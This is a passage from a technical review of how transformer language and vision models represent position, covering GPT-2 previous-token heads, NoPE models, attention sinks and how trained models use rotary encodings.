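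The blog post *The self hating attention head* gives better evidence that attention heads can suppress the current token. It studies another GPT-2 head, L1H5, in which tokens attend very little to themselves. Replacing the position embeddings with their mean had almost no effect on this pattern, whereas the token embeddings and the first feed-forward block mattered. L1H5 therefore seems to recognise the current token by its content, as Yedidia's account requires.

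The same trick appears in a toy model in *Sparse attention 2*, which has one attention layer and no position embeddings. Its token vectors lie on a circle, and training makes the attention score a negative multiple of the dot product. Because every vector has the same length, a token's score with itself is the lowest possible. When there are only two tokens, suppressing the current one is enough to find the previous one. In longer texts, the toy model can't tell the earlier tokens apart, so it can't reliably find the previous one. Liu shows in *Sparse attention 4* that the model learns a proper previous-token head once it has position embeddings. In GPT-2, the slope along the helix would distinguish the earlier tokens.

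### How L4H11 finds the previous token

Yedidia found that 69 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads attend more, on average, to the previous token than to a token at any other fixed distance. To rank them, Yedidia took each head's average attention at every distance and divided the second-highest average by the highest. The ratio is 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3, 0.18 for L5H6 and 0.01 for L4H11. If a head's attention scores fall linearly with distance, its attention weights shrink by the same factor with each step back, and a ratio of 0.33 means that the previous token gets two-thirds of the attention.

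L4H11 also differs in that its scores peak at the previous token, whereas those of L2H2, L3H3 and four other early heads dip at the current one. Yedidia reasons that a head can easily lower the score of tokens like the current one but has no comparably simple way to raise the score of whichever token came before. On this view, L4H11 must combine the rough signals that the six early heads left in the residual stream.

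That argument is too strong, because a head can produce such a peak from position embeddings alone. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes such a head in the first layer of a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. When the model received position embeddings without token embeddings, the head's score peaked at the previous token, and the softmax gave that token nearly all the attention. Another head in the same layer gave 59% of its attention to the token two places back. These heads largely fit the usual account, so the method Yedidia describes is at most one of several that a model can learn.

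In a second, more convincing test, Yedidia averaged the positional vectors inside the stream in groups of ten, instead of the rows of the table. Averaging just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's pattern, but averaging just before L4H11 barely affected L4H11. The early heads therefore seem to use the second helix, while L4H11 seems to use mostly something else.

L4H11 may find the previous token by its word rather than its index. If an early head copies "ninja" into the stream at "turtle", L4H11 could compare that copy with the words nearby. In a text made up only of "hello", the copy is the same everywhere, so subtracting the mean removes it from the vectors that Yedidia averaged. This would also fit L4H11's difficulty with repeated words, since the current token would match the copy as closely as the previous one does. Nobody seems to have tested this.

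Yedidia tested how L4H11 affects the rest of GPT-2 by asking the model to repeat "ninja turtle pirate". After the repeated "ninja", GPT-2 gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Yedidia then edited L4H11's attention so that, according to the theory, the information stored at "pirate" would indicate that "ninja" came before it. When Yedidia also doubled the head's output, "pirate" rose to 65% and "turtle" fell to 26%, apparently because the induction heads used the false information. Without the doubling, the edit made little difference, possibly because later heads also read the early previous-token heads directly. L4H11 can therefore redirect copying, but GPT-2 may not depend on it much in normal use.

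Yedidia's explanation comes entirely from an informal post about one small model. The post uses few prompts, and Yedidia judged many of the effects by eye from plots of 50 tokens. Later work supports some steps of the explanation, but nobody appears to have repeated the full analysis.

The model's weights could provide a further check on whether L4H11 reads from the early heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates a score for every pair of components in seven models, including the smallest GPT-2:

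C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the first component writes to the stream, R is the matrix through which the second reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means the second component is sensitive to the directions in which the first writes. Wang also used these scores to find two dimensions of the stream whose removal destroyed 82–96% of the ability to copy by induction in six models. Only an intervention could show that L2H2 and L4H11 communicate, because a high score between them would mean only that they could.

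Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, replaces whole attention patterns. A symmetry test on each head's average attention sorts GPT-2's heads into a positional class and a content class, with few in between. For heads well inside the positional class, Thornton reports that a fixed pattern based only on distance works as well as the learned one. This division contrasts with Yedidia's sliding scale, but Yedidia ranked heads by how sharply they favour one distance, and a head can be positional without favouring the previous token. Replacing a pattern also does not show how the head produced the original.

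### Shifting the indices

GPT-2 tolerates a blurred position embedding table much better than a shifted one. Sinha and colleagues started sentences at a later row of the table, so that token i entered the network as tᵢ + pᵢ₊ₖ instead of tᵢ + pᵢ, which left the distances between words unchanged. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Accuracy fell sharply in every model except RoBERTa. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they were not shifted, and shifting markedly changed its attention in every layer.

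Sinha and colleagues found the same weakness in OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, which also use position tables. Larger models were often affected more. Performance didn't fall steadily as the shift grew, and the models answered some prompts better when the positions started later.

In the most striking example, GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "the" when the positions are shifted by 10. The published code also adds two special tokens to the shifted prompt and none to the original, so the shift may not be the only cause. The main experiments avoid this problem because they used the same opening tokens at every shift.

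These results seem to conflict with Yedidia's, since a shift would barely affect a model that measured only distances along the helix. But averaging in groups of ten moves each token by only a few places, while a shift of 100 gives it a row from a distant part of the table. The shift also pairs position indices with amounts of preceding text that never occur together in ordinary training. A token with index 101 normally has 101 tokens before it, but in a shifted text it may have only one or two. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of this kind is the likely reason shifts harm text-generating models most.

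The second helix illustrates the mismatch. If early heads write an average of the rows they can see, that average covers rows 0 to 101 in an ordinary text but only rows 100 and 101 in the shifted one. L2H2 would then read the wrong vector even though the distances are right. Row 0 also matters because the attention sink that *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* describes depends on the first position's vector. This may help explain why all the models did much better when Sinha and colleagues kept the opening marker at its usual index and shifted only the rest of the text.

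Training can discourage this dependence on the starting point. *SHAPE* (2021) proposes adding a random offset to all the indices of each training sequence. Unlike GPT-2's training, this method encourages the model to rely on differences between indices, because a token's index is then little guide to how far it is from the start.

### Circuits that differ from place to place

A previous-token head may attend in the same way throughout a text but matter at only a few places. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known example in the smallest GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Previous-token heads act at the token after the first "John". An induction mechanism uses their output to signal that the name has occurred twice, and later heads then attend less to "John".

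Researchers call a set of components and connections that performs a task a circuit, and automatic methods for finding circuits usually ignore where in the text each connection acts. They estimate how much a measure of performance, M, would change if a connection carried its value from a different prompt:

importance ≈ (z* − z)ᵀ∇M

Here z is the output of the sending component, z* is its output on the other prompt, and ∇M is the gradient of M at the input of the receiving component. Researchers usually add up these estimates over all tokens. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors this causes. First, a connection that scores +5 at one token and −5 at another totals zero, although it matters at both. Second, a connection that scores 1 at each of twenty tokens totals 20 and outranks one that scores 15 at the single token that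 decides the answer.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the "Mary and John" task in the smallest GPT-2. For the first error, they ranked the connections once with cancellation allowed and once without it. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of their top 1% of connections, compared with only 3.9% when they repeated one method on different samples of prompts. For the second error, the corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

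Their own method scores each connection separately at each token. For attention, it gives separate scores to the query at the current token and to the keys and values at earlier tokens. On a task in which GPT-2 must complete the second of two years so that it is later than the first, the resulting circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Position-specific circuits also needed fewer connections in the other tests, including two on Llama 3 8B.

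When prompts differ in length, the seventh token may be a name in one and a verb in another, so Haklay and colleagues group tokens by role, such as "subject" or "starting year", and add up scores within each group. The choice of groups affects the result. When a language model proposed the groups unaided, it put all four digits of the starting year together. When given the tokens that influenced GPT-2 most, it separated the century from the last two digits, as human researchers had, and the smaller circuits then reproduced GPT-2's answers more faithfully. The groups must also come in the same order in every prompt, so two sentences that express the same thing in a different order need separate circuits.

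## Position information that comes from the causal mask

Under a causal mask, each token can attend to a different number of tokens, and a transformer can turn that number into a positional signal. The simplest case needs one attention head and a recognisable first token, such as the marker that many models place at the start of every text. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, construct such a head. Every token's vector has a 1 in its first coordinate, and only the marker has a 1 in its second. The head's keys read the first coordinate, so they are all identical, and each of the t visible tokens gets the same attention weight, 1/t. The values read the second coordinate, so the marker's value is 1 and every other value is 0. The output at the t-th token is therefore

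(1/t)·1 + (1/t)·0 + … + (1/t)·0 = 1/t

A wide enough feed-forward block can convert 1/t into t, and later layers can then use t to compute distances between tokens. For example, if the query at position t contains the entries (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1), their dot product is i − t. This falls by one for each position the key moves back, like an ALiBi penalty with a slope of 1.

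The signal is much more precise early in a text than late. It differs by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. If other material in the stream blurs it by 0.001, neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart after about position 30. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that a model can do less with this signal than with absolute position vectors. Barbero and colleagues prove that a NoPE head cannot form an exact previous-token pattern.

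### Position in trained NoPE models

Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, looked for positional information in trained NoPE models. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of English text, varying the positional encoding, and then trained probes to predict a token's index from its vector at each layer. In the NoPE model, the probe could not recover position at the first layer, but its predictions became informative within four layers. By the middle of the network, they were about as accurate as those for a model with a learned position table. Accuracy fell again in the last layers of every model. In the NoPE model, it was also lower later in the text, as one would expect from the 1/t signal.

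Haviv and colleagues then picked one token and shuffled all the tokens before it. The NoPE model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The experiment shows that word order affects the model's predictions, but two masked layers can distinguish word orders without computing the index that the probe found.

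Results from models that fill in hidden words support the idea that position information comes from the causal mask. These models have no causal mask, and they failed to learn without positional encodings. Their perplexity without the encodings was 147, compared with about 4 for the same design with a position table. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.

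### Signals that exist before training

A model can produce a positional signal without training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors instead of words into a frozen NoPE transformer with random weights. A probe could still estimate each vector's position, and its estimates were better when the network had more layers.

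The reason is that a randomly initialised head attends almost evenly to everything it can see. Its output at position m is therefore close to an average of m unrelated vectors, and averages of more vectors vary less. Chi and colleagues derive the variance of each coordinate of the attention output as

variance = d²σ⁴/m

where d is the width of the stream and σ the standard deviation of the initial weights. With the smallest GPT-2's settings, d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance is about 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.0002 at the five-hundredth. LayerNorm might seem to remove this information, since it rescales every vector to the same variance. But the stream at each token is the sum of the token's own vector and the attention output. Rescaling the sum leaves the ratio between the two parts intact, and that ratio still changes with position.

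This signal doesn't need a recognisable first token, but the tokens must differ. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that if every input token is the same, a NoPE model gives the same output at every position, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are. Yedidia isolated GPT-2's positional vectors with a text of one repeated word, but that method would detect no positional signal in a NoPE model without a start marker.

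*A Mechanism for Storing Positional Information Without Positional Embeddings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2024) proposes another signal that comes from averaging. The average at position 11 includes all ten vectors averaged at position 10, so the two averages are similar. If the vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and attention is even, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions m and n, where m < n, is √(m/n). This gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20. For positions 1,000 and 1,010 it is 0.995, so nearby tokens late in the sequence are again hard to tell apart.

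Their longer paper, *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measures the effect in small six-layer NoPE models on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits. It scores how often a token's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens, so random vectors score about 0.5. Before training, the score rose from about 0.5 at the input to at least 0.97 after the first layer. In trained models, it was 0.96 to 0.99 after the third layer and 0.76 to 0.85 after the last. The pattern disappeared when the initial weights were ten times larger than usual, probably because attention was no longer close to even.

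Training weakens the variance signal more. Chi and colleagues found that variance in a fully trained NoPE model still fell with position in the lowest layer, roughly as the formula predicts, but the higher layers departed from this pattern. In the trained models of the longer paper, the same kind of score for variance ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 after the last layer. Probes predicted position better from a vector's similarity to the last token's vector alone than from the vector's variance alone. Some of the models solved their tasks perfectly even though neither signal fully determined position, so according to the paper, neither is likely to be the whole explanation. The paper also used only short inputs, of at most 32 tokens.

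Both signals are by-products of averaging, and finding them with a probe doesn't show that a trained model uses them. Kazemnejad and colleagues looked for evidence of use by comparing the attention patterns of models trained with different encodings. The NoPE models' patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's learned distance biases and least similar to those of models with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE, and they conclude that NoPE models learn a form of relative position. But their measure takes the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one matching pair can make two otherwise different layers look alike.

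### From training without encodings to removing them

Judgments of NoPE have depended on which method it was compared with. In Haviv and colleagues' main experiment, its perplexity was 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a learned table, 12.93 for sinusoids and 12.51 for ALiBi. It nearly matched the learned table, which had been the standard choice in GPT-style models until then, but not ALiBi, which performed best.

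Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well models handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. They trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. In most of these tasks, the training examples had up to 20 items and the test examples up to 40. All the models did well at the training lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by T5's biases, with ALiBi in the middle and RoPE and sinusoids doing poorly. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* found instead that absolute position vectors did better than NoPE. It attributes the conflict to the training data, because its models were trained with the later position vectors and Kazemnejad and colleagues' models were not. Its NoPE models also performed poorly on a task that requires an induction head, even after an extensive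 search over training settings. For ordinary text, *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters did about as well as one with RoPE up to the training length of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, the NoPE model's errors grew less than the RoPE model's, but it still failed.

Gelberg and colleagues offer an explanation for NoPE's difficulties and a way round them. At the start of training, token vectors are small and attention is nearly even. They prove that in a NoPE model this evenness persists through all the layers and limits how fast a head can develop a preference for particular positions. RoPE makes some positions score differently from the outset. They also measured the gradients that would push a new head towards attending to the current or the previous token. These were larger with RoPE in every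 layer, and the gap grew with depth.

A model may need RoPE more while it is learning than afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues trained one model with RoPE and another without any positional encoding, each for 16,000 steps. They trained a third with RoPE for 14,000 steps, then removed the rotations for the last 2,000. The third model matched the first in perplexity and had lower perplexity than the second. They report similar results for existing models with up to 7 billion parameters, which could also retrieve information from texts twice as long as their training texts after RoPE was removed.

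The remaining positional information in such a model has to come through the mask. The extra 2,000 steps changed the model's weights, so the original may not have relied on the mask. The result shows that a trained network can replace its rotations quickly, although learning without them from the beginning is slow.

### Attention sinks

The first token is also important in models with explicit positional encodings, because many of their heads use it as an attention sink. A common explanation is that the softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, so a head that usually attends to earlier mentions of a name, for example, must still attend to something when there are none. Attending to a token with little information to copy is harmless.

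Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested whether sinks instead collect information about the text as a whole. They gave Llama, Qwen and Mistral models passages on four topics and trained a classifier to identify the topic from the vector at each position. In Qwen, the strongest sinks received up to 99% of a head's attention, but the classifier identified the topic from their vectors only 22% of the time, no better than guessing. In Mistral, the classifier was most accurate, at about 40%, at positions that received less than 1% of the attention. The mask guarantees this result for a sink at the first token, because that token can attend only to itself and so its vector can't contain anything about the rest of the text.

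Ruscio and colleagues also argue that a sink belongs to a particular token rather than a position, but their results suggest that both matter, to degrees that differ between models. When they moved the start marker to index 8, a sink appeared there with over 90% of the attention in both Llama and Mistral, but index 0 in Llama still received up to 59%. When they put a random uncommon word at index 0 instead of the marker, Llama's sink there almost vanished. For Mistral, they report only that the sink stayed below 40%, which doesn't show a reduction because its normal value was 27%. Qwen has no start marker, and its sink forms on whatever token comes first.

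A sink could also make the counting signal more useful late in a text. Suppose the first token's score is higher than all the others by about 6.9, which multiplies its weight by 1,000 relative to each of them. Its weight at position t is then

1000 / (1000 + t − 1)

The attention weight on the sink changes by 0.00025 between positions 1,000 and 1,001, which is 250 times the change under even attention. Between positions 10 and 11 it changes by 0.001, compared with 0.009 under even attention, so the sink makes late positions easier to tell apart and early ones harder. A model can benefit only if the head copies something recognisable from the sink, and Ruscio and colleagues do not test whether trained heads use sinks in this way.

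### Absolute position in RoPE models

RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, yet attention in RoPE models also varies with absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to two sources. The first is the total by which the softmax divides. If the score depends only on distance, as f(i − j), the weight that the token at index i gives to the one at index j is

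e^f(i − j) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = e^f(0) + e^f(1) + … + e^f(i)

The softmax denominator Zᵢ has one term for each visible token, so it depends on i. If all the scores are equal, the token at index 4 gives its predecessor a weight of 0.2 and the token at index 99 gives its predecessor 0.01. If the score is 0 at the current token and falls by 1 with each step back, Zᵢ is already 1.571 at index 4 and never exceeds 1.582, so the weights hardly change after that. The mask's effect on the weights should therefore be strongest at the start of a text and in heads that attend broadly.

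The second source is positional information in the residual stream, from which each layer computes its queries and keys. Ruscio and colleagues trace part of it to the first token. Because that token attends only to itself, its vector at every layer depends only on which token it is. In Llama and Mistral, where every text begins with the same marker, this vector was identical across all eight prompts tested and about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the text. Every later token can attend to this fixed vector, which makes it a good candidate for the recognisable first token in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction.

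To measure the dependence on absolute position, Ruscio and colleagues fitted each head's scores with a separate number for every distance and then added the two token indices to the fit. Across all heads, the indices explained only an extra 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance. For queries at the first five positions the figure was 25% to 31%, and after the first 25 positions it was below 2%. They then removed the causal mask from the trained models, so that Zᵢ has the same number of terms at every position, and attributed whatever dependence remained to the residual stream. The remaining share varies greatly with how one averages:

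| Model | Across all heads | Average of the layers' shares | First five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 62% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 66% | 51% |

Qwen's share is the smallest by every measure, but the order of Llama and Mistral depends on the measure. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' variants of RoPE and attention, but this is hard to establish from one model of each kind.

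The two sources are also less separate than the division implies. The fit uses scores from before the softmax, so a layer's own Zᵢ cannot affect it. If removing the mask changes those scores, the change must come from the outputs of earlier layers, carried by the residual stream.

Ruscio and colleagues tested the role of the first token in Llama 3.2 3B by replacing the start marker's embedding with that of a random vocabulary item. This removed 40% of the second component at the first five query positions. Replacing the first token's vector at layer 11 with an average of vectors from the middle of the same text removed 22%. Making that replacement at every layer raised the component to 128% of its original size. They suggest that the replacement vectors, which differed from text to text, introduced new variation that the fit attributed to position.

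The 40% figure is evidence that the start marker contributes, but it comes from a model without its causal mask. Without the mask, the first token can attend to the whole text, so its vector no longer depends only on the marker. The marker is also always at index 0 in Llama, so this measure can't distinguish a head that responds to the marker as a token from one that responds to its position. Ruscio and colleagues did not identify the sources of the other 60%.

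### Rebuilding position in vision transformers

Image models let researchers study RoPE without a causal mask. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, here in a 14 × 14 grid, and treats each as a token. Its version of RoPE rotates half of the coordinate pairs in each query and key according to the patch's row and the other half according to its column. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) switched off these rotations in chosen layers of four trained models, without retraining them.

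Mannes and colleagues measured how closely the similarity between two patches' vectors followed the patches' distance on the grid. To exclude the effect of neighbouring patches looking alike, they shuffled the image content and kept the positions in place. When they turned off all rotations, the positional structure disappeared. When they turned off the rotations in only the first six of the twelve layers, the structure was missing at first, but the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of it by the last layer. In models with a position table, they removed the table's main positional features near the start of the network, and the structure never returned because no later layer adds position again.

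RoPE supplies only distances, so these models also need a fixed point to work out absolute position, and the edge of the image seems to provide one. At the fifth layer, probes identified the row and column of border patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with only 14% to 56% for interior patches. A patch in the top row has no neighbours above it, so its softmax runs over a different set of distances. The start of a text has a similar effect on the first tokens in a language model.

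Language models should also be able to rebuild position information, since they too apply RoPE in every layer and a later layer can supply distances that an earlier one lacked. The causal mask would give them another source, because it keeps working when the rotations are off. But the figure of 50% to 71% shouldn't be applied to them, because it comes from image models with a fixed grid of 196 patches. A text may have many thousands of tokens, and at that length the signals from the mask are weak. Gelberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment by removing RoPE from language models, but they relied on retraining, so their results don't show how much a language model can rebuild with its existing weights.

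### What a removal experiment can show

When several sources can supply the same information, removing one of them may have little effect even if the model normally uses it. For example, Mannes and colleagues identified the head that contributed most to rebuilding position in each of three image classifiers. Switching off that head's rotations in the last six layers of an otherwise intact model lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. When the rotations in the first six layers were also off, the same change lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points. Any general fragility from losing half the rotations doesn't alone explain this difference, because switching off other heads' rotations in the same condition lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.6 points less on average.

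The same caution applies to the GPT-2 experiment in which averaging the rows of the position table barely changed the model's output. GPT-2 can work without the table's fine detail, but it may still use that detail when it is available. A stronger test would remove the table's detail and the mask's signal separately, then together. If each removal alone has little effect but removing both greatly degrades the output, each source can compensate for the loss of the other.

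The mask is difficult to include in such a test because removing it also lets every token see the words that follow. This never happened in training, so it could be the cause of any change in behaviour. Ruscio and colleagues tried smaller removals in Llama 3.2 1B. Deleting the direction in the residual stream that best predicted a token's index reduced the dependence on absolute position by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the sink reduced it by 8%, but switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. They read this as a sign that the information is spread over many directions and heads, in which case no small removal would have much effect.

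A remaining position signal may also fail to replace one that was removed. Mannes and colleagues tested a vision transformer that has both a position table and RoPE. When they turned off the RoPE rotations, a probe could identify a patch's exact position slightly more often than before (88.6% of the time, up from 85.1%), but the model's image classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%.

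## How trained models use rotary encodings

RoPE gives every attention head the same fixed set of rotation speeds, but training determines how much each head uses each one. A head can make its queries and keys long in one pair of coordinates, so that this pair dominates the attention score, and short in another, so that it has little effect. These learned lengths are the closest thing a RoPE model has to a learned position table.

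### A range of speeds

Each query and key in Google's Gemma 7B has 256 coordinates, which form 128 pairs. The pairs rotate at speeds ranging from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The slowest pair would take about 58,000 tokens to complete a circle, seven times the model's limit of 8,192 tokens. Half the pairs take more than 600 tokens to complete a circle, and 28 can't complete one within the limit.

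With RoPE, the distance between two tokens enters the computation only when a head multiplies a query by a key. A token also couldn't store its relative position as a single vector, because it is at a different distance from every other token. Researchers have to examine queries and keys together to learn how a head uses distance.

### Does attention fade with distance?

Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, argued that it weakens attention as the distance between two tokens grows, but Barbero and colleagues dispute this. The argument holds if the query and the key are the same constant vector, because every pair of dimensions starts out aligned and rotation can only reduce the alignment. With Gemma 7B's rotation speeds, the score between two such vectors falls to about 0.7 of its starting value at a distance of 10 tokens and to about 0.2 at 1,000.

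Real queries and keys rarely start out aligned, and rotation can bring a misaligned pair together. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query q and any distance r, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. The key is Rʳq, the query turned forward by r steps. If q⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of the query in pair k, the score is

score(i, j) = Σₖ |q⁽ᵏ⁾|² cos(gₖ(i − j − r))

Among whole-number distances i − j, only r makes all the cosines equal 1. Barbero and colleagues also prove that random queries and keys have an expected score of zero at every distance, and their simulations with random vectors show no decay with distance.

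The proofs show that RoPE doesn't force attention to fade with distance, but a trained model's queries and keys aren't random, so its heads could still learn to favour nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues therefore also examined the internals of Gemma 7B.

### Fast pairs and previous-token heads

"Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?" measured the average length of Gemma 7B's queries and keys in each pair of dimensions that RoPE rotates, over ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair's contribution to the attention score can't exceed the product of its query and key lengths, so a pair with short vectors has little influence. In every layer, the pairs that rotate slowly had by far the longest vectors, and only the first and last layers made much use of the fast ones. Prompts in Italian, Chinese, Python and arithmetic gave similar results. The value vectors,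 which RoPE does not rotate, did not show this pattern, so the rotation probably causes it.

Llama 3.1 8B has a larger base θ and handles much longer texts, but its long vectors are also in slow pairs. The band of long vectors starts at 500,000^(−40/64), or about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with about 0.0006 in Gemma. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the larger base helps by making more pairs slow enough. About 44% of Llama's pairs turn more slowly than 0.0006 radians per token, compared with about 20% of Gemma's.

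Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer stand out for their heavy use of the fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, whatever the words are. Barbero and colleagues found that the last layers of both Gemma and Llama also have heads that attend to the current token and use the fast pairs heavily. They can't explain what such a head is for, since the residual stream already carries each token's information forward. They suggest it may be a flaw in training.

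A previous-token head needs fast pairs because slow ones barely turn between neighbouring tokens. Suppose all queries equal one vector and all keys equal that vector turned forward by one step, which is the construction above with r = 1. With a single pair turning at 1 radian per token, the alignment peaks at distance 1 but is nearly as high at distance 7 and almost exactly 1 again at distance 45. The head needs more speeds to rule out these false matches. The table gives the average alignment when it also uses two of Gemma's other speeds, 0.56 and 0.32 radians per token.

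| Speeds used | Distance 1 | Distance 0 or 2 | Distance 7 | Distance 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| 1, 0.56 and 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.78 | −0.11 | 0.72 |

Each extra rotation speed removes a false match but makes the immediate neighbours harder to tell apart. Longer vectors make up for this by magnifying every difference in score. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum text length, a RoPE head of this kind can give the previous token an attention weight arbitrarily close to 1.

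The proof that a NoPE head can't do the same uses a text of three tokens, a start marker followed by the same word twice. Without positional encoding, the two copies of the word have identical keys, so the last token attends to them equally and neither can receive more than half of its attention. The proof covers a head working alone, such as one in the first layer. By a later layer, the causal mask may already have made the two copies different.

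Gemma's previous-token head resembles the construction only loosely. Over seven tokens of one prompt, the previous token's score was 18% to 45% of the maximum possible for vectors of those lengths, whereas the construction would reach 100%. The heads that attend to the current token came closer, at roughly 70% to 90%. Barbero and colleagues expected this difference, because a previous-token head also has to learn a separate rotation for every pair. The head still strongly favors the previous token, which outscored the current one by at least 10.6 in all seven cases and so received at least about 40,000 times as much weight after the softmax.

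### Diagonal attention patterns

A head's attention can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. A head that always attends to the token a fixed distance back produces a diagonal line. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these lines slashes and look for them in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They count a head if it gives, on average, at least 10% of its attention to the token at one fixed distance. They find such heads in all three models for distances below five.

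The diagonals persisted when Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary prompts with random tokens. Most heads kept more than half of their usual attention at the preferred distance, and many attended to it more than usual. This shows that these heads don't depend on meaningful text. The weights that produce the pattern come from training, although Cheng and colleagues call it intrinsic to the architecture.

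The explanation again starts from constant vectors. In these heads, the queries before rotation are nearly the same for every token, or the keys are, or both. On average, one direction accounted for over 90% of the squared length of at least one of the two sets. If both are constant, the words drop out of the score and leave a sum of waves:

score(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ cos(gₖ(i − j) + φₖ)

The heights Aₖ and starting angles φₖ are the same for every pair of tokens. The waves peak together at one distance and partly cancel at others, which produces the diagonal. Barbero and colleagues' previous-token head is the special case in which each φₖ equals −gₖ. When only the keys are nearly constant, the formula is a rougher approximation because the queries can still change the waves from token to token.

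Cheng and colleagues explain the constancy only in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors all make a similar angle with a common axis, and the heads' query and key matrices mostly pick up the part along that axis. For Qwen, they attribute the constancy to a large constant vector that the model adds to every query and key. But they also describe this vector as much smaller than the part that varies with the token, which would imply the opposite.

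They then tested which speeds matter by dividing the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and stopping the rotation of six pairs in one group at a time. Stopping fast pairs weakened the diagonals most, stopping medium pairs had a mild effect, and stopping slow pairs had the least. This test is better evidence than vector lengths because it changes the attention pattern directly. The result for slow pairs is weak evidence, though, because they hardly turn over the few tokens around the target. Stopping them would make little difference there even if the head relied on them.

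Some heads in Llama and Qwen also have faint diagonals at distances of 500 tokens or more. One head in Qwen's first layer attends 937 tokens back. Cheng and colleagues had to lower their threshold from 10% to 0.1% to find these diagonals. The lower threshold is only about three times what perfectly even attention would give at that distance in a 6,000-token text. The same account seems to fit, but the paper doesn't establish whether the rest of the model uses such weak signals.

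The paper also partly explains why training produces previous-token heads. Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent creates one in the first layer of a small two-layer model, and that the second layer then learns to use it to match content. The proof assumes that all token vectors share a common component, that fast pairs act on this component, and that slow pairs act on everything else. Because it assumes this division, it can't explain why a model would use fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content.

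### Slow pairs as channels for content

Most of Gemma's long query and key vectors are in slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the model uses these pairs to match content, because rotation disturbs them least. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token still has an alignment of 0.995 after 1,000 tokens, so a query and a key that match in such a pair match almost equally well anywhere within that distance.

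Their most detailed example is a head that detects apostrophes. In "I'm", the token "m" attends to the apostrophe just before it. When the previous token isn't an apostrophe, the head attends to the start marker instead. Fast pairs help the head check the previous token, while its attention to the start marker comes mainly from pair 119, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token.

In pair 119, the queries of ordinary tokens are all about (−4.1, 11.3). The keys of ordinary tokens are about (11.2, −3.5), and the start marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3). The dot product of query and key is −85.5 for an ordinary token and +24.9 for the marker. Gemma divides scores by √256, or 16, so the marker gains an advantage of 6.9, which the softmax turns into a factor of about 1,000. An apostrophe in the right place can overcome this advantage, with a total score of about 7 compared with about 2 for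 the marker.

This head uses both kinds of pair for one task, so "positional" and "semantic" describe its parts better than the whole head. Its slow channel gives only weak evidence about content in general, because it only has to separate the start marker, which is always the first token, from everything else.

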